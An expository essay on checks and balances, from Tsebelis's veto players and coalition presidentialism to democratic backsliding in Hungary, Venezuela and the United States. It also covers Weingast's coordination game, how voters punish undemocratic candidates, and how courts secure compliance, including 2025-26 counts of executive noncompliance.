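In 1995, the political scientist George Tsebelis set out to explain deadlock without dividing countries into presidential and parliamentary ones. He counted veto players, the people or groups who must agree before existing policy can change. The constitution creates some of them, such as the American president and the two chambers of Congress. Party politics creates others, such as the partners in a coalition government.

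Suppose pension spending is now 50 on some scale, and each veto player would accept any figure closer to its target than 50 is. A president whose target is 30 would accept anything between 10 and 50. A legislature whose target is 40 would accept anything between 30 and 50, so the two could agree on any figure in that range. If the legislature's target were 60, it would accept only figures between 50 and 70, and no change could satisfy both.

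If a senate joins the original pair and its target is 35, it would accept anything from 20 to 50, so the range of possible agreements stays the same. If its target is 48, it would accept only 46 to 50, and the range almost disappears. An additional body restrains the others only if it wants something different, which is why party loyalty is a problem for Madison.

Parliamentary systems can deadlock too, since a government of four quarrelling parties can have more veto players than an American president and Congress of the same party. But Tsebelis suggests that when policy cannot change, a parliamentary system is likely to lose its government, while a presidential system may lose its democracy. This agrees with Linz's point about fixed terms.

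The evidence for that last step is weaker than Linz's argument suggests. Cheibub, Przeworski and Sebastian Saiegh examined almost all the democracies that existed between 1946 and 1999. Presidents whose party lacked a majority formed a coalition more than half of the time. Minority governments passed their bills about as successfully as majority coalitions did, and democracies were no more likely to break down when the president had no majority coalition. These results make deadlock an unlikely general explanation for breakdown, though it could still have destroyed a particular democracy, such as Chile's.

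Fixed terms have also become less rigid. In a 2007 book on presidential impeachment, Aníbal Pérez-Liñán showed that Latin American legislatures had begun to remove presidents without the army taking over. Brazil's Fernando Collor resigned in 1992 during his impeachment trial, and Venezuela's Carlos Andrés Pérez lost office in 1993 after the Senate allowed his prosecution. A conflict that might once have led to a coup now ended with only the president's departure. Linz had underestimated how far legislators could adapt the rules.

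### How presidents buy off their rivals

Since its return to democracy in the 1980s, Brazil has had many parties and separately elected presidents, the combination that should worry Linz and Ackerman most. Its presidents have usually governed by giving other parties ministries and influence over spending in return for votes in Congress. The Brazilian political scientist Sérgio Abranches named this arrangement "coalition presidentialism" in 1988. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won the 2022 election with the support of nine parties.

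For *Coalitional Presidentialism in Comparative Perspective* (2018), Paul Chaisty, Nic Cheeseman and Timothy Power interviewed some 350 legislators in nine countries in Africa, Latin America and the former Soviet Union about how presidents keep support. The methods included cabinet posts, control over the budget and the legislative agenda, the president's influence within parties, and informal exchanges of favours. A president could rely more on one when another was in short supply or its drawbacks had grown too great.

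These bargains can make a divided government workable, and a partner that threatens to leave may restrain the president more than an opposition that never shared power. In March 2016 the largest party in President Dilma Rousseff's coalition left it, and by the end of August Congress had removed her. But legislators have less reason to investigate a president they depend on for posts and money. Madison's mechanism stops working when the people in the two branches work together, even though the branches still have different members and all their formal powers.

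Private payments are the clearest form of this. In 2012 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted 25 people over a scheme that paid legislators to support Lula's first government. In Peru, Fujimori's party won only 52 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, and his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed members of other parties to form a majority. Montesinos kept records and videotapes, which the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used to compare the bribes. The typical bribe to the owner of a television channel was about a hundred times as large as one to a politician, and politicians typically got somewhat more than judges.

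McMillan and Zoido inferred that Montesinos regarded television as the most dangerous check on his power. Another possible reason politicians were cheaper to bribe than television channels is that he could do without any particular politician, whereas a single independent channel could expose the whole scheme. In either case, the legislature and the courts were separate from the presidency and fairly cheap to buy. This fits Dahl's view that groups outside government do much of the work of restraining it.

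### Coups and takeovers have different causes

Most of the survival studies treat every breakdown as the same kind of event. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Politics*, Ko Maeda separated cases in which outsiders such as the army overthrew a democracy from cases in which elected leaders ended it themselves. He found that the two kinds of breakdown had different causes.

Milan Svolik made a similar distinction in *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015). In his statistical model, the risk of a coup falls sharply and stays low once a democracy has lasted long enough. He found no similar drop in the risk of a takeover by an elected president or prime minister.

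The older estimates may therefore be a poor guide to the danger from elected leaders. There were many coups between 1950 and 1990, so a constitution's record in that period mostly reflects how well it withstood the military.

Pérez-Liñán, Nicolás Schmidt and Daniela Vairo studied that danger directly in *Presidential Hegemony and Democratic Backsliding in Latin America* (2019), which covers 18 countries from 1925 to 2016. They found that democracy was at greater risk when presidents controlled both the legislature and the high courts, a condition they call hegemony. These results point to the danger of a president whom nobody in government can block, whereas Linz had feared a president whom Congress could block.

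The finding supports Madison's diagnosis, since accumulated power was associated with abuse. It offers less support for his remedy, because all 18 countries formally had separate branches, but their presidents sometimes gained control of the others. The order of events is also hard to establish, because a president may capture a court as part of a takeover that has already begun. In that case, hegemony would be an early stage of the breakdown rather than its cause.

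### Hungary and Venezuela

Hungary had a form of Ackerman's constrained parliamentarianism in 2010, with a single-chamber parliament and a powerful constitutional court. In April that year, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally won about 53% of the party-list vote. The electoral system turned this into 263 of 386 seats, or 68%, which was more than the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution.

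Another rule required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. But a two-thirds majority could amend that rule like any other, and the new majority repealed it. Parliament adopted a new constitution in April 2011, a year after the election, without a referendum. The government also changed how parliament chose constitutional judges and reduced what they could review. New election rules then helped Fidesz in 2014, when it won 45% of the list vote and again took two-thirds of the seats.

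Hugo Chávez faced more obstacles when he became president of Venezuela in February 1999. Other parties held a majority in Congress, and the 1961 constitution did not provide for an assembly to write a new one. After the Supreme Court allowed the question, Chávez bypassed Congress by asking voters to approve such an assembly. His supporters won more than 90% of its seats in July. The assembly restricted the work of Congress in August and dissolved it in December, after voters approved the new constitution.

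Separation of powers therefore delayed Chávez by less than a year. Many voters despised Congress, and he could use against it the claim Linz had identified, that a president speaks for the people as much as a legislature does. Orbán did not need that claim, because his parliamentary majority already controlled both lawmaking and the executive.

Venezuela's separate elections did give the opposition another chance. In December 2015 it won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly while Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, was still president. In a parliamentary system, that result would have brought down the government. But the outgoing assembly had just added loyal judges to the Supreme Tribunal, which blocked several of the new legislators and then declared the new assembly's acts void. As a result, the opposition could do almost nothing with the assembly during the years it controlled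 it.

Neither system stopped its leader, but they failed in different ways. In Hungary, a single election could give one party the power to change every rule. Ackerman's series of referendums would have dealt with this, and so would a rule that a two-thirds majority could not repeal. Venezuela's constitution required victories in several institutions, but the president replaced one of them and used another against the third. Two countries are too few to show which weakness is more common, but they are enough to show that parliamentary government offers no general protection against executive takeover.

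### Limits on executives in 2025

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks country experts to rate many features of each political system. Typically five or more experts rate each feature, and a statistical model combines their ratings. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, and the limits that legislatures and courts place on the executive.

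Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Democracy Report 2026* that legislative limits on the executive weakened substantially in 21 countries between 2015 and 2025 and strengthened in only four. They count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 were no longer democracies. V-Dem's steering committee summarizes the same data more calmly, noting that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as ten years earlier.

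Hungary has the largest fall among countries whose decline began from a period of stability, losing 0.45 points since 2009. Nord and colleagues have classed it since 2018 as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but does not meet the standards of a democracy. The scores stop at the end of 2025, before Hungary's election of April 2026. Venezuela is in the same class and is among the lowest-rated countries in the world. Parliamentary and presidential systems are both well represented in the ten largest declines of this type, which include parliamentary India and Greece and presidential Mexico, Argentina and the United States. This list cannot show which system is safer, because it leaves out the countries that did not decline.

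Military coups also still happen. Soldiers took power in Burkina Faso in 2022 and in Niger in 2023, and both countries have since become closed autocracies. El Salvador's score fell almost as fast between 2019 and 2021 as scores do after a coup, although an elected president, Nayib Bukele, was responsible. His party won control of the legislature, which replaced senior judges and in 2025 abolished limits on presidential terms.

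Peru is an exception that Madison would have recognised. Nord and colleagues cite writers who blame its decline on "legislative authoritarianism", meaning that Congress has become the dominant and abusive branch. The country had seven presidents between 2021 and early 2026, and voters had directly elected only one of them to the post. Linz worried about presidents whom nobody could remove, but Peru's experience suggests that removing them too easily also damages a presidential system.

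The United States' score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest fall of any country, and its rank dropped to 51st out of 179. V-Dem puts the plausible range for the new score at 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall is much larger than the uncertainty in that score. V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, most recently 2024, so the fall reflects changes in other areas, mainly limits on the executive, the rule of law, civil liberties and freedom of expression.

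The separate score for legislative limits on the American executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century. Nord and colleagues describe this as a loss of one-third, though it is about 29%. The rating for whether Congress would investigate wrongdoing by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Judicial limits weakened much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

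Experts' ratings are judgements, and people who follow politics closely may react strongly to a president they find alarming. Nord and colleagues also use more dramatic language than the steering committee, calling the speed of the American decline unprecedented in modern history. The committee notes that there were larger drops in 36 country-years since 1789, the largest in the Netherlands in 1940. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with other elected leaders. By V-Dem's measure, Orbán took about four years to bring about a decline of the same size.

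Linz regarded the United States as the great exception among presidential systems, and he thought its loose, undisciplined parties helped it survive. Those parties have since become much more disciplined, which on his account should have led to more dangerous confrontations between president and Congress. Instead, the decline that V-Dem records in 2025 came under unified government.

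## The case that checks last only while citizens defend them

Orbán and Chávez both dismantled limits on their power with the support of many voters, and the citizens who objected were too few to stop them. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that rulers respect limits only when it is in their interest, which requires citizens to act together against violations. A ruler can often prevent such joint action by wronging some citizens and rewarding others.

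### How a ruler divides his opponents

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler can leave both groups alone, exploit both, or exploit one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. A group loses something by challenging him, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to the game. When the ruler exploits a group, it loses 6 but he gains only 3, because half of what he takes is wasted. If he exploits only one group, he gives 1 of the 3 to the other. For the table, suppose also that the ruler starts with 6 and each group with 8, that each group loses 1 by challenging him, and that a defeated ruler gets nothing.

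| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler leaves both groups alone | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| He exploits both, and neither challenges | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| He exploits A, and neither challenges | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| He exploits A, and only A challenges | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| He exploits one or both, and both challenge | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose they play once and the ruler exploits A. B gets 9 by staying out and 7 by joining a successful challenge, so B stays out. A expects this and does not waste 1 on a hopeless protest. The ruler gets 8, more than he would get by respecting everyone's rights.

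If the same people meet year after year, two very different outcomes are possible. In one, the ruler exploits A every year, B takes its share, and neither group resists because neither expects the other to. This is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing course alone.

In the other, both groups challenge any violation, whoever the victim is. If one group ever stays out, they stop defending each other and the ruler exploits both from then on. B could gain 2 this year by abandoning A, but it would lose 6 in every later year. B therefore defends A unless it values each year at less than a quarter of the year before. The ruler expects a joint challenge and leaves both groups alone. Weingast's citizens can therefore defend each other out of self-interest, the same motive Madison relied on in officials.

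The payoffs are identical in the two equilibria, and only the groups' expectations of each other differ. The groups need to agree on what counts as a violation, since B may see an ordinary tax where A sees theft. A constitution can help by publicly listing the limits, so that both groups know they share the same standard for when to resist.

Weingast applies this to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, Charles II drove Whigs out of town governments, and their Tory rivals mostly approved. His successor, James II, then turned on the Tories, and leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to intervene in 1688. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things a king could not do, such as suspending laws or raising taxes without Parliament's consent. This list made any later violation easier to recognise, but it cannot explain why the parties united against James, because they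 had done so before it was written.

A shared list may not be enough if people have too much to lose. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a lasting constitution must also lower the stakes of politics. Its example is the American rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. An owner who expects the other party to confiscate his land will tolerate a lot from a ruler who keeps that party out of power.

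Officials also face a coordination problem. A ruler needs administrators to carry out a violation, and an administrator who refuses alone can expect to lose his job. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-known human rights laws can help administrators coordinate, because the laws affect what they expect one another to do when given such an order.

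### What happens when people play the game

Cason and Mui had people play the game in a laboratory. Leaders used divide-and-conquer less often when they met the same people repeatedly than when they met them once, but they still chose it at least half the time.

Repetition also helps the leader, who can remember which beneficiary challenged him and make that player his next victim. The leaders in the experiment did this. When Cason and Mui ran a version in which the two players swapped labels at random, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, beneficiaries became significantly more likely to challenge. A secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, which is one reason a ruler may find them harder to intimidate than legislators, whose votes are public.

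Letting the players signal their intentions to each other also reduced divide-and-conquer substantially. The beneficiary's message mattered most. A victim has an obvious reason to resist, so the beneficiary learns little from his promise to do so. When a beneficiary says he will give up his share to challenge, the victim learns that resistance might work.

Two players in a laboratory can coordinate far more easily than millions of citizens, and they risk much less. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which conditions help than about how often real rulers succeed.

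### Whether law restrains presidents at all

In *The Executive Unbound After the Madisonian Republic*, Posner and Vermeule (2011) say they think a powerful presidency is inevitable in the modern world. According to Aziz Huq's review, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, their thesis is that law, Congress and the courts do not meaningfully constrain the executive in practice. Healy (2011), a more hostile reviewer, quotes their remark that the legally constrained executive is "now a historical curiosity".

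They argue that Congress and the courts are slower than the president and know less about what the government is doing. Congress therefore gives him broad powers, and judges hesitate to second-guess how he uses them. But presidents still have to win elections and keep the public's trust. A president suspected of bad faith may even limit himself to reassure the public. Franklin Roosevelt did something like this in 1940, when he put Republicans in charge of the War and Navy departments.

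The best reply is that public opinion depends partly on law. Richard Pildes, co-author of the party account, answered the book in a Harvard Law Review article. He argues that even a president who cared only about political advantage would have reason to obey the law, because people who think he has broken it will trust him less. This is close to Weingast's point about constitutions, since voters cannot punish a president for exceeding his powers unless they have some idea of what those powers are.

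Law can also bind a president who would prefer to ignore it. When Barack Obama took office in 2009, he ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison closed within a year. Congress barred him from spending money to bring the prisoners to the United States, and the prison was still open when he left in 2017. Posner and Vermeule could answer that the closure was unpopular, so politics would have stopped him anyway. But Obama obeyed the ban while he kept objecting to it, which is hard to explain if statutes don't matter.

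### Why voters might remove the checks themselves

If checks on power depend on citizens to defend them, it matters whether citizens want them. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, poor voters may reasonably prefer an unchecked president, because checks leave politicians with so little that a rich elite can bribe them cheaply.

An example with invented numbers shows when the preference makes sense. Suppose checks stop the president from stealing, so the poor receive 100 in public benefits. If the elite is organised, it bribes him to cut this to 40. Without checks, he steals 20 but is too expensive to bribe, so the poor get 80 whether or not the elite is organised. The poor are better off with checks if the chance of an organised elite is below one in three. At one in two, they can expect only 70 with checks and do better without them.

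One of their cases is Ecuador, where about 64% of voters approved a new constitution in September 2008. It allowed President Rafael Correa to run for immediate re-election and gave presidents a way to dissolve the legislature. Ecuadorians had reason to think the old system served them badly, since three elected presidents had lost office early between 1997 and 2005. They may also have liked Correa, who was spending heavily on social programmes, and we can't tell these motives apart from the vote total alone.

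The calculation also leaves out what an unchecked president may do next. In December 2015 a legislature controlled by Correa's party voted to abolish presidential term limits from 2021. Voters restored the limits in February 2018, again with about 64% in favour. They got the chance because Correa's successor and former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, had fallen out with him and wanted to stop him from returning. Moreno's ambition helped to check Correa's, as Madison expected, but Moreno needed the voters' support to restore the limits.

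### How many voters punish a violation

Most Americans tell pollsters that they value democracy, but they give up nothing by saying so. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, tested whether they would sacrifice anything for it. In 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of about 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates for a state legislature. The candidates' parties, policies and personal backgrounds varied at random.

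In some pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that favoured the other party or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Because Graham and Svolik assigned these positions at random, the votes such a candidate lost measure how much voters penalised the position.

The average penalty was about 12% of the candidate's vote share. It fell to 3.5% in contests that resembled real ones, between a Democrat and a Republican with their parties' usual policies. Only about 13% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over a violation if it meant voting for the other party. Supporters of both parties punished violations by their opponents more severely than violations by their own side.

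Polarization explains much of this. The further apart the candidates are on policy, the more a voter sacrifices by punishing the one he agrees with. Voters near the centre give up less by switching, and they did much of the punishing. In Weingast's terms, a loyal partisan whose own side breaks the rules is in B's position.

Graham and Svolik found a similar pattern in a real election. The evening before Montana's special election for the House in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare those votes with the ones cast on election day. Gianforte lost more support in politically mixed precincts than in strongly Republican ones, and he still won by about six points.

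*Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Yale's summary of the research, quotes Svolik as saying that voters' failure to stop aspiring autocrats in Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela should therefore not surprise anyone. The comparison is reasonable, but a 3.5% penalty can still matter. In 2016, 2020 and 2024, the state that decided the American presidency had a margin of less than two points. The penalty matters much less in a safe legislative district. It could also be smaller in a real campaign, where a candidate would deny the charge or describe the conduct in more innocent terms.

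Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski reach a more hopeful conclusion in *No Blank Check* (2022). In surveys over several years, Americans generally disliked presidents making policy alone, and this attitude was fairly stable and related to their beliefs about the rule of law. In experiments, a president who got a policy through Congress earned more approval than one who imposed the same policy alone, even among people who wanted that policy.

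The two sets of findings are compatible. Respondents can disapprove of how a president acted without giving anything up, whereas Graham and Svolik's respondents might have had to help elect the other party. Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner disagree more sharply, finding that party and policy preferences largely determined whether people supported particular unilateral actions. A general dislike of presidential power may still affect the average response, even if partisans make many exceptions for their own president.

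Later experiments suggest that some voters do not notice they are making an exception. Suthan Krishnarajan reported in 2023 that people tend to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when they agree with the politician's policies. This is a serious problem for Weingast's argument, because a written limit cannot coordinate two groups that disagree about whether anyone has crossed it. Svolik and three colleagues also found tolerance for undemocratic candidates in candidate-choice experiments in seven European countries, particularly among supporters of the illiberal right.

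### What rivalry can still do

Citizens willing to resist need to know when to do it. In Weingast's game everyone sees what the ruler has done, but in Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) each citizen knows only how he himself has fared. If small protests also go unseen, no citizen can tell whether enough others are angry, and the ruler can safely keep everything for himself.

Fearon argues that regular elections solve this problem. The vote count shows how many people are dissatisfied, and if a ruler cancels or blatantly rigs an election, everyone sees at once that the ruler has broken the rules. When a ruler tilts the rules gradually, as Orbán did, citizens have no such clear signal.

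Rival branches can provide public signals between elections. A court ruling against the president or a vote to condemn him may not stop him, but people learn of it at about the same time and know that others have too. Madison expected something similar from the states. He wrote in No. 46 that federal encroachments on their authority would be "signals of general alarm", and that the states would then plan their resistance together.

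This is a more modest job than the one he gives the branches in No. 51. Officials who defend their offices don't have to be able to stop a ruler by themselves if enough citizens respond when they object. But whether citizens respond depends on who is objecting. Voters learn little from an opposition party that would have attacked the president whatever he did. They learn more from an objection by his own party, for the same reason that the beneficiary's message mattered most in Cason and Mui's experiment, though party loyalty makes such objections rare.

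Madison tried to rally the states against a federal law in 1798, but failed. The Federalist Congress had made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the president or Congress, and prosecutors used the law against newspapers that supported Jefferson's party. Madison and Jefferson secretly drafted protests for the legislatures of Virginia and Kentucky. No other state joined them, and several with Federalist majorities condemned them. The protests stopped no prosecutions, but they gave the opposition a constitutional argument to campaign on. Voters then turned the Federalists out of the presidency and both chambers of Congress in the elections of 1800 and 1801, and the law expired the day before Jefferson took office.

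## Whether courts can restrain rulers without money or force

Voters had to get rid of the Sedition Act of 1798 because the judges would not. Several Supreme Court justices presided over trials under it and treated it as valid. Even judges who wanted to resist would have had little power to do so. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 78*, published on 28 May 1788, that courts control neither armed force nor public money, have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depend on the executive even to carry out their rulings.

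Hamilton meant this as reassurance. He wanted federal judges to keep their posts during good behaviour, and he argued that judges this weak could not threaten anyone's liberty by themselves. But Madison's mechanism requires means as well as motive, so it needs an explanation of why a ruler with soldiers and money would obey a court.

### Why a ruler might obey

One explanation for why a ruler would obey a court is that voters would punish him for refusing. The political scientist Georg Vanberg developed this explanation in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005). Suppose a government would gain 10 by keeping a policy that a court has struck down, but would lose 25 in public support if voters noticed. If the chance that they notice is 60%, the expected loss is 15 and the government obeys, but if the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 5 and it ignores the ruling. Judges can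 make the same calculation, so they have reason to be boldest where the public is watching.

Vanberg tested this on rulings by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court between 1983 and 1995. He could not observe public attention directly, so he looked at whether the court had held an oral hearing, which attracts press coverage, and whether the subject was simple enough for ordinary voters to follow. The court was more likely to strike down a law under both conditions. The hearings are imperfect evidence because the judges decide when to hold them and may choose cases where they already expect to rule against the government.

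Visibility also doesn't help a court that the public disagrees with. In 1995 the same court ruled against a Bavarian regulation that required a crucifix in every elementary school classroom. The ruling was front-page news, and most Bavarians disliked it. By the end of that year, the state legislature had passed a law that kept the crucifixes up unless a parent objected for serious reasons.

Tom Ginsburg, a legal scholar, proposed a different motive for politicians in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). A party that expects to lose office may want an independent court as insurance against its successors. Suppose the court sets a party back by 10 units a year while it governs, by blocking its plans, and benefits it by 30 units a year while it is in opposition. The party is better off with the court if it expects to spend more than a quarter of its time out of power. When South Korea's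 politicians negotiated a new constitution in 1987, three of them had a real chance of becoming president, but none could count on it. They created a constitutional court that became one of the strongest in Asia.

This is close to Madison's own reasoning, since selfish politicians protect a check on themselves. But it fails with a ruler who thinks he will never have to leave office. Fear of losing can even make politicians interfere with courts more. Maria Popova compared election and defamation cases in Russia and Ukraine and found that Ukraine's closer political competition had led politicians to put more pressure on judges, because a favorable ruling could help them survive the next election.

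Judges can also protect themselves by not giving orders that a ruler will ignore. In the most famous example, Madison, as Jefferson's secretary of state, withheld the commission of William Marbury, whom the previous president had appointed as a justice of the peace, and sent no lawyer when Marbury sued. Chief Justice John Marshall held in 1803 that Marbury had a right to the commission, but that the Supreme Court could not order Madison to deliver it because the law that let the Court hear the case was unconstitutional. Marshall thus claimed the power to set aside acts of Congress without giving Jefferson an order he could disobey.

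This caution makes compliance records hard to interpret, because a court that only gives orders it expects rulers to follow will have a high compliance rate even if it restrains nobody.

### Dahl's 1957 study and what came after it

Dahl thought the Supreme Court rarely needed to be so careful, because it rarely disagreed with the national majority for long. In the 1957 study he counted 78 cases since 1789 in which the Court had struck down provisions of federal law. When it struck down an important law within four years of its passage, while the majority behind the law was probably still in place, Congress usually got its way eventually. Dahl attributed this to turnover on the Court. A seat had fallen vacant about every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to choose about two justices in a four-year term.

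Even if the majority eventually wins, a court that delays it for many years is a substantial check. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on goods made with child labour in 1918 and did not reverse itself until 1941, 23 years later.

Jonathan Casper objected in 1976 that Dahl had counted only federal laws. Dahl's method left out *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), which held racially segregated public schools unconstitutional, because the laws in that case came from states and a local school board. Casper also extended the count to 1974 and found that the Court had begun to strike down federal laws much more often. Keith Whittington later partly defended Dahl's argument by showing that national politicians often welcome an active court, which can discipline local officials and take the blame for decisions that would divide a party.

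Such rulings may achieve little by themselves. Gerald Rosenberg pointed out in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that in the 1963–64 school year, almost a decade after *Brown*, only about 1.2% of Black children in the former Confederate states attended school with white children. The figure rose quickly only after Congress and the executive threatened to withhold money from segregated schools. Matthew Hall replied in 2011 that this was an especially hard case. Judges can throw out a conviction without anyone else's help, but they rely on school officials to carry out a desegregation order.

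Dahl's finding therefore concerns how often the Court opposes a lasting majority, and is little evidence of whether rulers obey when it does. It implies that a court has a better chance of restraining a governor, or a president who has lost public support, than a popular national government.

### Courts and freedom in other countries

Rafael La Porta and three fellow economists (2004) recorded how long senior judges serve in 71 countries, whether judges' decisions count as a source of law, whether courts can review legislation, and how hard the constitution is to amend. Countries with more independent judges had more economic and political freedom, and constitutional review was also associated with political freedom.

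However, written rules can have little effect. Stalin's 1936 constitution, for example, declared Soviet judges independent. Comparing countries at one point in time also can't show whether the courts produced the freedom or whether free countries tend to give judges secure posts.

Douglas Gibler and Kirk Randazzo (2011) followed 163 countries from 1960 to 2000, so they could better see the order of events. Countries with well-established independent courts were less likely to slide towards authoritarian rule, while new courts were associated with a higher risk of collapse. This fits Vanberg's account, because a court needs time to win the public support that deters rulers from disobeying it. The findings also fit the possibility that courts last only where democracy was already fairly safe.

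### Georgia in 1832 and Little Rock in 1957

Georgia claimed authority over the Cherokee Nation, whose land its citizens wanted. In 1831 it sentenced two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, to four years' hard labour for living there without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (March 1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land and reversed the conviction. Georgia sent no lawyer to argue the case, and it kept both men in prison after the ruling.

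President Andrew Jackson probably never made the remark attributed to him, that Marshall had made his decision and could now enforce it. It first appeared in print in 1864, nearly twenty years after Jackson's death. The Court's order went to a Georgia court, not to Jackson, and the justices had gone home for the year before they could respond to that court's refusal. The remark does fit his attitude, since he wrote to a friend that the decision had fallen "still born". He helped free the missionaries only when South Carolina began refusing to collect federal tariffs, because he wanted to keep Georgia from joining it. Georgia's governor pardoned them in January 1833. The ruling did not help the Cherokee, whom the army drove west in 1838, and thousands of them died.

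In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered their admission. He withdrew the Guard when a judge ordered him to stop, and a mob took its place. President Dwight Eisenhower had little enthusiasm for *Brown*, but he put the Arkansas Guard under federal command and sent about a thousand paratroopers, who walked the students into school. Faubus closed the city's high schools the following year.

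In both cases, state officials disobeyed the court, and the outcome depended on whether the president chose to help it. When the president himself loses a case, no one can step in to enforce the ruling as Eisenhower did. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the executive, as NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025) notes. Public opinion and Congress can still make it too dangerous for a president to refuse. Nixon surrendered his tapes after a unanimous Supreme Court ruling in July 1974. They ended his presidency within weeks, but refusing to hand them over would almost certainly have ended it too.

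### How often officials disobeyed American courts in 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration has faced more than 700 lawsuits. Estimates of how often it disobeyed the resulting orders differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

The Washington Post's reporter read 337 lawsuits for a count published in July 2025. AlterNet's *'Shocking': New report reveals scope of Trump's 'intentional noncompliance' with courts* quotes the Post as counting cases in which someone had *accused* officials of defiance, a much looser test than a judge's finding. The Associated Press counted only lawsuits in which a district judge had ruled that officials were violating an order, and its results appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026). AP reporters started with watchdog groups' lists, added cases from the press and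 checked them against court records, according to WTOP News' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* (2026). Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) uses a test between these two, because it also includes cases where judges voiced serious concern without a formal finding.

Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, looked only at cases in which immigration detainees asked a judge whether their detention was lawful. They drew on press reports and judges' lists, and used programs written by the AI model Claude to search court dockets. People then checked every case.

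| Count | Result | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, July 2025 | 57 of 165 cases the government lost | An accusation of defiance |
| Just Security, November 2025 | 26 cases | A finding, or serious concern, that officials had not complied |
| Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, May 2026 | 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked the government | A ruling that officials were violating an order |
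| Pompilio and Wittes, April 2026 | 300 detention cases | Any specific order that officials did not fully follow |

The last figure includes both trivial and grave violations. Officials missed filing deadlines in 143 of the cases, sometimes by an hour. They released detainees late in 110 cases and deported people despite a judge's order not to in eight. Minnesota accounts for 199 cases and New Jersey for 57, partly because lists of violations already existed there.

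The closest thing to a rate comes from New Jersey, where a judge ordered the government to report its own violations. Davis Vanguard's *Federal Judges Confront DOJ's Growing Noncompliance Amid Mass Deportation Push* (2026) reports more than 50 violations in 547 cases over about two months. The Justice Department official responsible expressed regret and called them unintentional. That is plausible for many, since lawyers were handling far more cases than usual, but another judge thought the list was incomplete. Pompilio and Wittes find error a less convincing excuse when the same violations recur across the country.

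The administration's defenders object that the judges were often wrong. Higher courts allowed the underlying policy or limited the judge's response in 15 of the 31 lawsuits the Associated Press counted. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents made most of the findings, though seven of the 29 judges were Republican appointees. The objection is relevant to whether the policies were lawful, but it doesn't excuse the violations, because a party normally has to obey an order until a higher court suspends or overturns it. Legal scholars and former judges recalled at most a few violations in a full term under other recent presidents, but their recollections aren't a comparable count, and earlier administrations also faced fewer such orders.

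Judges in the detention cases nearly always obtained compliance eventually. In *The Soft Suspension of Habeas Corpus*, Kocher describes a case in which officials had failed to release a detainee or give him a hearing. Patrick Schiltz, Minnesota's chief federal judge, ordered them to free the man or send the acting head of the immigration enforcement agency to court in person, and they freed him. The threat worked because it gave one identifiable official a personal reason to obey. But such threats rarely led to punishment, and most courts never learned who was responsible for a violation.

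### Delay and evasion

Instead of openly refusing to obey a court, officials can claim to obey while changing very little. The law professors Daniel Deacon and Leah Litman call this "legalistic noncompliance", and Lawfare's *The Chaos and Cruelty of DVD v. DHS* applies the phrase to the Trump administration's early immigration cases. By mid-2025, according to Lawfare, Trump had not directly defied the Supreme Court, but officials had delayed, looked for loopholes and claimed to be confused.

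The case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia shows how long a government can delay complying with a court. The government admitted deporting him to El Salvador in breach of an immigration court's order, and on 10 April 2025 the Supreme Court backed a judge's order that it "facilitate" his release. Officials then disputed the meaning of "facilitate". Five days after the ruling, the judge found that they had "done nothing at all", as quoted by Just Security. An appeals court reminded them of Eisenhower's view that a president must support federal court decisions. Abrego Garcia returned on 6 June, eight weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling.

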